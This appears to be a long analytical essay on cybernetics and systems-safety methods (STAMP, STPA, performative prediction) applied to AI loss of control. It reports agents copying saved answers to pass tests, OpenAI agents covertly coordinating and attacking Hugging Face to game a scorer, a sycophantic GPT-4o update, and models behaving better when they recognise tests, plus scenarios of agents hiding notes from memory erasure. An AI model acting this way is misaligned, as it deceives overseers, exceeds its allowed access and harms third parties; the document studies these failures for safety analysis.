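*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a clearer case from loops meant to let agents improve themselves. Results from earlier evaluations were still in the agents' workspace. Agents repeatedly listed the directory, opened the saved results and copied the expected answer for the current case word for word. The developers discovered this by luck, because the cheating runs passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

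More searching would not have helped, because the agents had already found what the score rewarded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also suggests, based on tests in simple grid worlds, that better exploration alone may not fix such failures.

Rewiring is safer when the regulated variable stays tied to its purpose however the system changes, as it did in Di Paolo's light-seeking robots. When he swapped their left and right sensors, the activity of their artificial neurons went out of range, their connections changed, and eventually they found the light again. The robots regulated neural activity rather than distance from the light. This was a workable substitute because he had evolved them both to find light and to keep their neural activity stable.

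Ashby knew the link could fail. In *Design for a Brain* he warned that an ultrastable system with badly placed limits "may seek an inappropriate goal" or fail to act when in danger. He compared this to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove. Like the girl, an agent that has copied the answers gets no signal that anything is wrong.

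Developers can keep the measurements and answers out of the agent's reach, plant impossible tests, and ensure that only people can change the limits. Sudden, irreversible harm needs a separate barrier, because a slow loop reacts only after something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues recommend one for agents that type commands into a computer. It would classify commands as read-only, recoverable or destructive, and require a person to approve every destructive one, however confident the agent was.

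Closing a loophole after an agent has adapted to it can destabilize the agent. Ashby once joined two of the homeostat's magnets with a glass fibre, so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, and its switches moved until they reached settings that made it stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more, because the new settings depended on the fibre. An agent that relies on saved answers may likewise fail when someone deletes them. It would then search again, and could settle on another loophole if any remain.

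## Loss of control as a failure of the whole control structure

The safeguards against goal drift and tampering depend on people and software outside the agent. For example, someone has to read the alerts and decide when to stop a run. Some safety engineers therefore see safety as a property of the whole system of people, rules and machines rather than any one part. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after staff had noticed several warning signs, which makes the incident a good test case for this view.

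### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an influential version of the view called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats a system as a set of control loops that must keep it within limits called safety constraints, whereas traditional methods look for components that might break. An accident happens when the loops fail to enforce these constraints, which is possible "even when every individual component is working correctly", as *Why failure based thinking is not enough for AI safety* puts it.

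NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt produced a brief signal in the touchdown sensors. The software registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the specification that the software followed did not mention them.

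Each controller in STAMP, whether a person or a program, has a control algorithm (its rule for choosing actions) and a process model (its picture of the thing it controls). Controllers form layers. Engineers control a machine, managers control the engineers, and regulators control the company. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) lists ways AI can disrupt each part of a control loop. For example, a sound rule may become inadequate as the AI changes, and people may be too slow to intervene, as Wiener warned. The higher layers also have delays. *Engineering a Safer World*, a LessWrong essay named after Leveson's book, quotes her warning that standards can take years to change and may lag behind the technology.

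### The four steps of STPA

Analysts use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find such failures in advance. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an imagined AI company where an agent runs experiments on secret code. The agent can edit files and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

Analysts begin by listing losses, which are the outcomes they want to prevent, and hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Mylius listed six losses, including stolen secrets and lost productivity, and started from 18 hazards. He followed one of them, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, through the remaining steps. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not send such data to outsiders.

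Next, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what feedback each controller receives. Mylius's diagram includes the agent, its user, a weaker AI model that checks its work, a human auditor, and a team that can shut the agent down.

Analysts then ask how each command could cause a hazard. STPA has four kinds of unsafe control action, which the table illustrates with Mylius's examples for the shutdown command.

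| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The team doesn't shut the agent down when it leaks data |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The team shuts the agent down although it has leaked nothing |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The team shuts the agent down too late |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The agent stays off long after the investigation is over |

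An unnecessary or overlong shutdown wastes research time, even though it leaks no data. Wasted research time is also on the list of losses, so the method requires analysts to consider the harm done by stopping.

Finally, STPA analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why someone might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the team notices an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because of pressure to finish the research. In another, the agent persuades the auditor to approve malicious code. In a third, a command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks whether the erasure worked. The agent might also hide notes in ordinary files so that they survive the erasure. Of these causes, only the bug is a component failure in the ordinary sense.

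### What STPA has found so far

According to Mylius, AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, discussions and forecasts but describe no systematic method. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss, based on a comparison with an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario. That sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that STPA found gaps in it. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

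Mylius cites a pilot study at Google that is better evidence of practical value. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to analyse the reliability of a service. Google judged that earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But Google made this judgement in hindsight, the study covered ordinary software, and it did not compare STPA with another method.

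Barrett and colleagues wrote a table of prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific causes. They did not compare methods either. One entry covers a kill switch that fails because the AI obeys only when obedience doesn't interfere with its own goals. They left out systems in which several AI agents interact, as happened in July 2026.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports hazards that "classical STPA never raises", such as a call to a language model that nobody logs. The paper found them by widening the system boundary to include the AI tool that helps engineers carry out the analysis, then applying the usual steps. This shows a limitation of STPA, which can only find hazards in whatever the analysts decide to include.

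The LessWrong essay *Engineering a Safer World* predicts that STAMP and its methods will be "way more effective" than current ones. An experimenter could test this by describing a real system to several teams that don't know how it later failed, then having some use STPA and others a different systematic method for the same number of hours. The experimenter could then count how many of the actual causes each team foresaw and how many of its warnings were irrelevant.

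### Control as setting and achieving goals

STAMP starts from a system and its safety constraints, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from people and what they lose when they lose control. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling the sunrise. Controlling other things is useful but not enough, as in the paper's example of a farmer who can't cook and so stays hungry even after a great harvest.

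Their definition has four requirements, each of which can fail:

- People must be able to set goals and change them. A group that can't agree on a goal fails this requirement, and so does one that can't abandon a bad goal.
- They need a working control loop, made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Readings may be biased or late, decisions may stall, and actions may come at the wrong moment.
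- They need requisite variety, which here means enough power, time and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole and must not clash with each other. A sales team that promises more than the factory can make fails this requirement.

The reward-maximising picture mostly concerns the fourth requirement. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, because disrupting their control is enough. They conclude that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

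The conclusion follows from the definition of control. If control means achieving one's goals, then anything, however simple, that reliably prevents this takes away some control. Under the three grades, this counts as vocabulary rather than a discovery about AI.

### Whether the definition is too broad

Barrett and colleagues quote two narrower definitions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The table applies all three definitions to the same cases.

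| Case | Chin and colleagues | EU code | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduling program crashes and a hospital cancels a day's operations | Yes, over that day's operations | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face and OpenAI later shuts them down | Yes, over keeping the tests isolated | Yes, for a time | No, because OpenAI could still stop them |
| A model copies itself to where nobody can reach it but disturbs nothing | Only over containing the model | Yes | Yes |

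The escaped model is the danger most people in AI safety have in mind. Under the broad definition, the escape may look less serious than what went wrong at the hospital until the model starts to interfere with something people want.

Chin and colleagues partly answer this by saying that control comes in levels and is relative to a person or group, so a hospital can lose control of one day's schedule and keep control of everything else. They also cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues to rank losses of control by severity and persistence. On those scales, the cancelled operations would rank low and a permanent escape potentially very high. Without such a ranking, the definition is too broad to help a regulator decide what to prevent first.

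The word "attainable" raises another problem. If AI makes some goals impossible and people stop wanting them, they may reliably achieve all their remaining goals and so appear fully in control. Chin and colleagues count losing the ability to set goals in some area of life as a failure, but to detect it, an observer would have to know what people would otherwise have wanted. That is especially hard if the change is as slow as accounts of gradual disempowerment describe.

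The definition is more useful for diagnosis than the narrower ones because investigators can use the four requirements to decide where to look for the causes of an outcome, not just to classify it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test that resumed on 7 July. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. In perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, that flaw did not allow a break-in, so the task was impossible.

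OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring system, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

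The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit. They didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, so they could have scored full marks without attacking anyone. In STAMP's terms, the agents had a false process model of the scorer.

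Most of the important agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR's transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attackers. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This weakness in the evidence is a practical case of the problem in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*.

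### Where the loops failed

METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The evidence about both comes from OpenAI itself, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The company's admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but outsiders can't easily tell what it left out.

Investigators can use CAST, a method related to STPA, to look for failed control loops after an accident. Mylius notes that others have applied it to the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the Boeing 737 Max, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CAST for AI Systems* (2025) proposes it for AI incidents. An informal version for July 2026 might look like this:

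| Date | Event | What the loop lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | A channel to the people who later led the response |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue | A rule for when to stop |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests after repairs | An accurate picture of what the agents had been doing |
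| 8–13 July | Agents regroup and attack Hugging Face | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads to an investigation and a shutdown | Speed |

The decision on 27 June is the most instructive. Responders traced the suspicious activity to the test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, so the sensing worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then advised that stopping the test "was not required". In STPA's terms, nobody gave the necessary command. OpenAI stopped the tests 23 days later.

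On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the same service and caused an outage. Responders took the service offline, repaired the weakness they had found and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders responsible did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen agents leaving messages in May, so their process model was wrong. The repair left the agents' tendency to cooperate and cheat unchanged. The command to restart tests on 7 July did harm because it came too early, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

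During the attack, the main gap was in sensing. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company has since improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert would also have helped only if it led to a stop, and an alert on 27 June did not.

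Hugging Face had to repair its own control loop. The break-in happened on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off access on Monday. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that severe alerts now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. This is accurate, but the signs look clearer in hindsight. Judging the decision of 27 June fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

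OpenAI's planned changes address most of these gaps. The company now requires reasoning monitors for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

### Bad incentives and weak controls

The reward-maximising picture explains why the agents cheated. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks. STAMP explains why people did not stop them for weeks.

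An experiment OpenAI ran afterwards is the best evidence that safety depends on more than the model. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, without retraining it, could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

Even cutting the failure rate of individual agents a hundredfold may not make a large group safe. If 1% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure, that cut would reduce their number from 200 to two. But if those two can tell the others what they have found, many more may join in, as happened in July. A failure rate measured on separate agents therefore can't show how safe they are together.

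Mylius anticipated parts of the incident in his analysis, published the year before. His hazards included an agent setting up unauthorised communication channels, and his scenarios included a late shutdown and notes hidden in shared files. But the channels hazard was on the list he started with, so STPA did not discover it. The hidden notes in his scenarios were one agent's messages to itself, not to other agents. He attributed the late shutdown to commercial pressure, whereas OpenAI describes weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings. The match is encouraging, although scenarios this general would fit many incidents.

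*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), published the month before the attack, contains a more specific constraint. Safeguards must always match the model's actual capabilities, and if they don't, the company must strengthen them or restrict the model. This is hard to satisfy in a test like OpenAI's, because the company runs the test to find out what the model can do. To satisfy the constraint, it would have to choose safeguards for a model considerably stronger than the one it expects.

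### Beer's viable system model

The British management theorist Stafford Beer proposed a remedy for warnings that get stuck on their way up. His viable system model lists five functions an organisation needs to survive: operations, coordination between them, day-to-day control, planning based on what is happening outside, and policy-setting. Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. Beer added an "algedonic" channel, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure, which carries urgent signals past intermediate managers to someone with the authority to act. Such a channel could have taken the warnings of May and June directly to OpenAI's leaders, though they might still have let the test continue. A channel that passed on every alert would soon have overwhelmed them.

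Telukunta and colleagues include the algedonic channel in their scheme for overseeing AI agents, but their three studies do not test Beer's model. For example, they classified 82% of documented agent failures as involving more than one of their own four layers, and found that none of 22 software tools fully covered problems that arise between agents, but both results could hold even if Beer was wrong. A company could test the channel in drills by planting warning signs in simulated incidents and sending some through the normal chain of command and others directly to the top. It could then compare how long each route took to produce a decision and how many false alarms senior staff had to handle.

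## Second-order cybernetics: when the observer is part of the system

STAMP's control diagrams include the people who watch an AI system, but not the analyst who draws the diagram. Second-order cybernetics includes the analyst too, because its central idea is that whoever describes or steers a system is part of it and changes along with it. For example, a company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings may also be changing the users who will give the next ratings.

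### Mead, von Foerster and Pask

The anthropologist Margaret Mead applied the idea before it had a name. In 1967 she asked the new American Society for Cybernetics to look at itself as a system. In the end of her address, which the society has published (American Society for Cybernetics, 2010), she asked how many members it needed, who should not join, and how it would avoid ageing until young people no longer wanted to belong. She also suggested setting an end date for the society, which the members could extend. Sweeting writes in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes* that she had made a similar proposal to another young systems society, with little effect at the time.

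Heinz von Foerster turned this into a general principle. His lecture *Cybernetics of Cybernetics* (1979) defined first-order cybernetics as the study of observed systems and second-order cybernetics as the study of observing systems. In one of his examples, Mr X calls a painting obscene, and we learn a lot about Mr X but very little about the painting. The EOLSS encyclopedia article *Second Order Cybernetics* (2024) dates the field's development to between 1968 and 1975. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later made observation central to his theory of society.

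Von Foerster also called objectivity nonsense, because an observer needs certain properties to describe anything at all. This goes too far. Someone has to decide to measure a room's temperature and read the thermometer, but the next person to read it will also get 16°C. Judgments of obscenity depend more on the observer than temperature readings do, and judgments of a chatbot's "helpfulness" are somewhere in between.

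The British cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished first-order analysis, which states the system's purpose, from second-order analysis, which states the observer's own purpose. An engineer gives a first-order analysis when she says that a thermostat is there to keep a flat at 20°C, and a second-order analysis when she adds that the landlord hired her to cut the heating bill.

For von Foerster, including the observer in the description was a matter of ethics, since people who leave themselves out can claim they were only obeying orders. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he later argued that no evidence or logic can settle whether a person is apart from the universe or part of it, so each of us has to choose and is responsible for the choice. By his own account, then, the field starts from a choice that can't be proved or tested.

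### Three claims under one name

Writers on AI use "second-order" for at least three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

An observer attributes goals to a system, as in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, where the observer decides which states count as good. The choice isn't arbitrary, because someone who decides that a chess program is trying to lose will predict its moves badly.

Another claim is that observing or describing a system changes it. For example, an election poll may change how people vote. Experiments can test this claim, and people who ignore it can do real damage.

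Wang and colleagues instead use "second-order" to describe an agent that monitors its own reasoning. For example, such an agent should notice when it has been more confident than its results justify, and change its method. They define a second-order regulator as a function that takes the performance history of an ordinary regulator and returns a new control rule.

They credit this to von Foerster and summarise his point correctly, but their formula leaves out the observer. Ashby's homeostat, built almost 20 years before Mead's speech, fits the formula because its slow loop replaced connections that had performed badly. An engineer can add such a monitor to an agent and still remain outside the system.

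The difference matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots using a reward model that predicts human judgements. Wang and colleagues call this second-order regulation and conclude that improving the reward model is likely to help more than enlarging the chatbot. But if the chatbot also changes the people making those judgements, an accurate reward model is not enough, because it will predict judgements that the chatbot helped to form.

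### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact mathematical form to the claim that observation changes the observed. It studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually deal with such shifts by retraining the model on new data, which the model has also influenced.

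In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the videos with the longest predicted watch times more prominently. Suppose people watch a video for 1 + b × prediction minutes. The 1 comes from the video's quality, and b is the strength of the platform's influence. At each retraining, the model takes the last observed watch time as its new prediction.

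| b | Successive predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | overshoots, then settles at 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | grows without limit |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | swings ever wider |

With b = 0.5, a prediction of 2 makes itself true, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With b = 1.5, the only prediction that makes itself true is −2, and retraining moves away from it from any other starting point. (A negative watch time is impossible anyway.)

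Each retraining multiplies the distance from the self-fulfilling value by b, just as each step in the idealised room multiplied the error by 1 − gain. A b of −1.5 therefore produces the same kind of swings as a gain of 2.5. A b of 1.5 corresponds to a gain of −0.5, the gain of a heater connected backwards.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

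ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss measures the model's errors, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. A high γ means the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. For squared errors in the video example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so b must lie between −1 and 1.

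If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts the risk of a jam on a road. When the prediction is below 50%, drivers choose the road and it jams; otherwise, it stays clear. Retraining will alternate between predictions of 0% and 100% forever, and no prediction is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute. It proves that algorithms with low regret, which do almost as well as the best fixed prediction in hindsight, still reach a form of stability however people respond. In the road example, an algorithm could achieve low regret with predictions that hover around 50%.

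### When the best prediction is wrong

A prediction is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. It is optimal if no other prediction would have a lower loss once its effect on the data is included. In the video example with b = 0.5, a prediction of 2 is both stable and optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show the difference between the two. In one version of their example, the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ, where θ is the number the developer can adjust.

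| Model | θ | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is wrong about the coin but has the lower error, because exaggerating its bias makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A system that minimised its errors in this sense would likewise have an incentive to make people more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimise for this advantage, since it treats the latest data as given. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close to each other when a model's influence on the data is weak.

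Hardt asked what developers can do when the influence is strong, and one answer is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty of weight δ, the next prediction in the video example becomes (1 + b × prediction)/(1 + δ). If b is 1.5 and δ is 1, the predictions settle at 2 minutes instead of growing without limit. But people then watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes, so the stable prediction is half the true value.

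That may not matter to a platform that only wants to rank videos, because the penalty shrinks every prediction in the same proportion. Hardt notes that this no longer holds when the influence varies from video to video. Suppose one video's quality is worth 1.5 minutes and its b is 0.5, while a more sensational video's quality is worth 1 minute and its b is 1.5. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 1 and 2, so the worse video ranks first.

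Developers can also estimate b before a loop runs away. Without a penalty, each change in the prediction is b times the previous one. For example, if the predictions are 0, 1 and 2.5, they change by 1 and then by 1.5, so b is 1.5. This calculation is valid only if the quality and the influence both stay constant between rounds.

Hardt extends the analysis to language models that learn from a mixture of real and generated text. If half of each training set comes from people and half from the previous model, any excess of goblins in the text should halve with each generation. But if the reward also triples the excess each time, it grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation.

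How strongly people respond to a real system has to be measured. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation that used real credit records but an assumed rule for how applicants would change their details, so the results provide little evidence about any actual bank.

### When an AI can change what people want

The video platform influences people as a side effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what happens when an agent can raise its reward by changing the person who gives it. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had proposed that machines should learn what people want by observing people's behaviour. This is harder if the machine's actions change what people want.

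In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and believers rate the next one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, an agent that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, because three conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

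The result depends on which Bob does the rating.

| Whose rating counts | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Bob at the end | Converts him even if it plans only one step |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone if he starts out normal, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one |
| Every Bob there could be, each with a veto | Does nothing |

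Using the initial Bob's preferences can also harm people, even though it looks like the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that acts on the initial Derek's preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him from quitting, however miserable he becomes.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably help either. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob if it uses his ratings at each moment, but it will choose clickbait, which pleases users at first and later destroys their trust. An agent that plans further ahead can account for that loss of trust, but it can also find more ways to influence people.

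Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each one either allowed influence people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. The mathematics can't determine which influence is legitimate. If the AI introduced Bob to exercise, which he dreaded at first and then came to love, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve. Somebody has to decide whether to judge the influence by Bob's original preferences or his new ones, as Pask would have expected.

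### The GPT-4o update

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the rule that uses Bob's final rating, because people judge a reply after reading it. A model may therefore learn to win them over by flattering them, sounding confident, or hiding information.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the updated model was sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead after a small trial with users went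 well.

The case fits the reward-maximising picture at least as well as the second-order one. If users already liked agreeable replies, their ratings were a poor proxy for what was good for them, and nobody's preferences had to change. Three days was also too short for many rounds of retraining. Showing that a chatbot changes the preferences of the people who rate it would require different evidence. A company could ask people to rate a fixed set of old replies, give some a flattering model and others a neutral one for a few months, and then have them all rate the same replies again. If the group with the flattering model became fonder of flattery, this would show a change in the raters, since the replies were the same both times.

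### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are also a form of observation, and language models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had them rate how test-like each one was. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test higher than a random piece of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a simple human baseline. Models and people both did better with transcripts of agents at work than with chats.

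A model might recognise a test and still behave normally. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

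By February 2026, Apollo had found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment.

A model that can recognise tests could misbehave much more often in real use than its test results suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real work. If it recognises 80% of tests, the misbehaviour rate measured in testing is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it also misclassifies 10% of real work as tests, the rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%, more than three times as high.

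Retraining can make the distortion worse. Developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may be selecting for the ability to recognise their tests, so that each round of testing makes the next less informative. Even a mistaken belief about being observed can change behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents held back answers because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts.

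### What *Measuring the Machine* measures

Rebecca Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (University of Sydney, 2026), extends the idea to AI evaluation in general. She argues that machines, societies and humans jointly produce values in what she calls MaSH Loops, and that benchmarks help shape what a model appears to be. On this view, nobody can establish whether a model is aligned by examining only the model.

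Johnson's main instrument, the World Values Benchmark, is more conventional than the theory. It uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and freedom. She gives a model several paraphrases of each question and calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer. She then averages over the paraphrases, corrects for the model's bias towards particular answer options, and compares the resulting distribution with the distribution of answers in each country.

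Comparing distributions of answers is better than counting right answers. Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on a question and a model gives 95% to the majority's answer. The model would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only for the most common answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is zero when they match and 0.80 bits here.

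Johnson applied the benchmark to PaLM, a Google model from 2022. On whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. PaLM could not have influenced the people in the survey, who answered before chatbots were in wide use, so this result measures the model's answers at one moment and not a feedback loop.

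The method also doesn't quite fit the theory. Johnson found that LaMDA, another Google model, gave very different answers about family when she changed "important" to "not important" or "unimportant". She interprets this as sensitivity to wording rather than evidence of a stable underlying view. Yet using sets of prompts made her benchmark more reliable, and correcting a bias makes sense only if there is a truer value to recover. Wording also affects people's survey answers, but few survey researchers conclude that people have no opinions.

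Johnson's chapter on property comes closer to studying a loop. An automatic valuation can influence a house's price, which then becomes data for later valuations. Johnson maps such relationships as arrows, and the methods of performative prediction would add a measure of each arrow's strength. An experimenter could raise the valuations of randomly chosen houses by 10% and record the sale prices. If prices rose by 4%, the influence would be about 0.4, and the valuations should settle down as the model is retrained on those prices.

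A similar experiment could test whether people and models shape each other's values. Researchers would randomly assign people to use different models for several months and give them the same survey before and after. They would then train new models on each group's conversations and check whether the models' values had shifted in the same direction as the people's. Without such an experiment, joint production remains only a plausible description.

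### Which came first

None of these findings depends on anything von Foerster wrote, and the dates also make it hard to credit them to second-order cybernetics. Hardt traces the study of predictions that affect their own outcomes to work on economic forecasting published between 1928 and 1954, before Mead's speech. Perdomo and colleagues built their framework from statistics, game theory and the study of causation. Carroll and colleagues started from the mathematics of reinforcement learning and drew on Parfit. People discovered sycophancy and the recognition of tests by using and testing the models.

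Johnson's thesis has the strongest case for a connection to second-order cybernetics. It draws on enactivism, the view that minds arise from an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Francisco Varela, a biologist who helped found enactivism, also developed the logic of self-reference that von Foerster cited in his 1979 lecture. But the thesis's quantitative methods come from survey research and statistics.

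So far, second-order cybernetics has mostly supplied vocabulary for things that other fields discovered. It might have been a useful warning to OpenAI in April 2025, since it directs attention to the people giving the ratings as well as the model receiving them. To show that it offers more, its supporters would have to predict something specific before anyone else did, for example that people who rate one company's chatbot every day will gradually come to judge all chatbots by its style. But Carroll and colleagues' model allows for the same drift, so confirming this prediction would not show that the cybernetic theory was needed.

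## Social systems theory: aligning AI with a society that is not one agent

Carroll and colleagues modeled one person, Bob, and asked which version of him an AI should serve. Aligning AI with a society is harder, because a society may have no preferences of its own. Niklas Luhmann's social systems theory is the most radical version of this idea, since it leaves people out of society altogether. Some AI researchers warn, on other grounds, that AI systems may each serve their users well but together produce a world that few of those users want, and Luhmann's theory supports this warning.

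### Communications and minds

Luhmann held that society consists of communications, not people. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) explains the theory to researchers who want AI systems to give reasons for their decisions. Each communication joins information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a woman says "It's cold in here" while looking at an open window. The information is the temperature, and the utterance is her choice to mention it in those words. Understanding happens when a listener distinguishes what she said from how and why she said it, and replies "I'll shut the window."

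In Luhmann's sense, a communication succeeds whenever another communication can build on it, even if the listener misunderstands. If a woman makes a remark and a listener misunderstands it and offers her tea, they have communicated, but if nobody notices the remark, there is no communication. Claude Shannon's information theory instead measures how well a receiver recovers the sender's message, regardless of what the message means.

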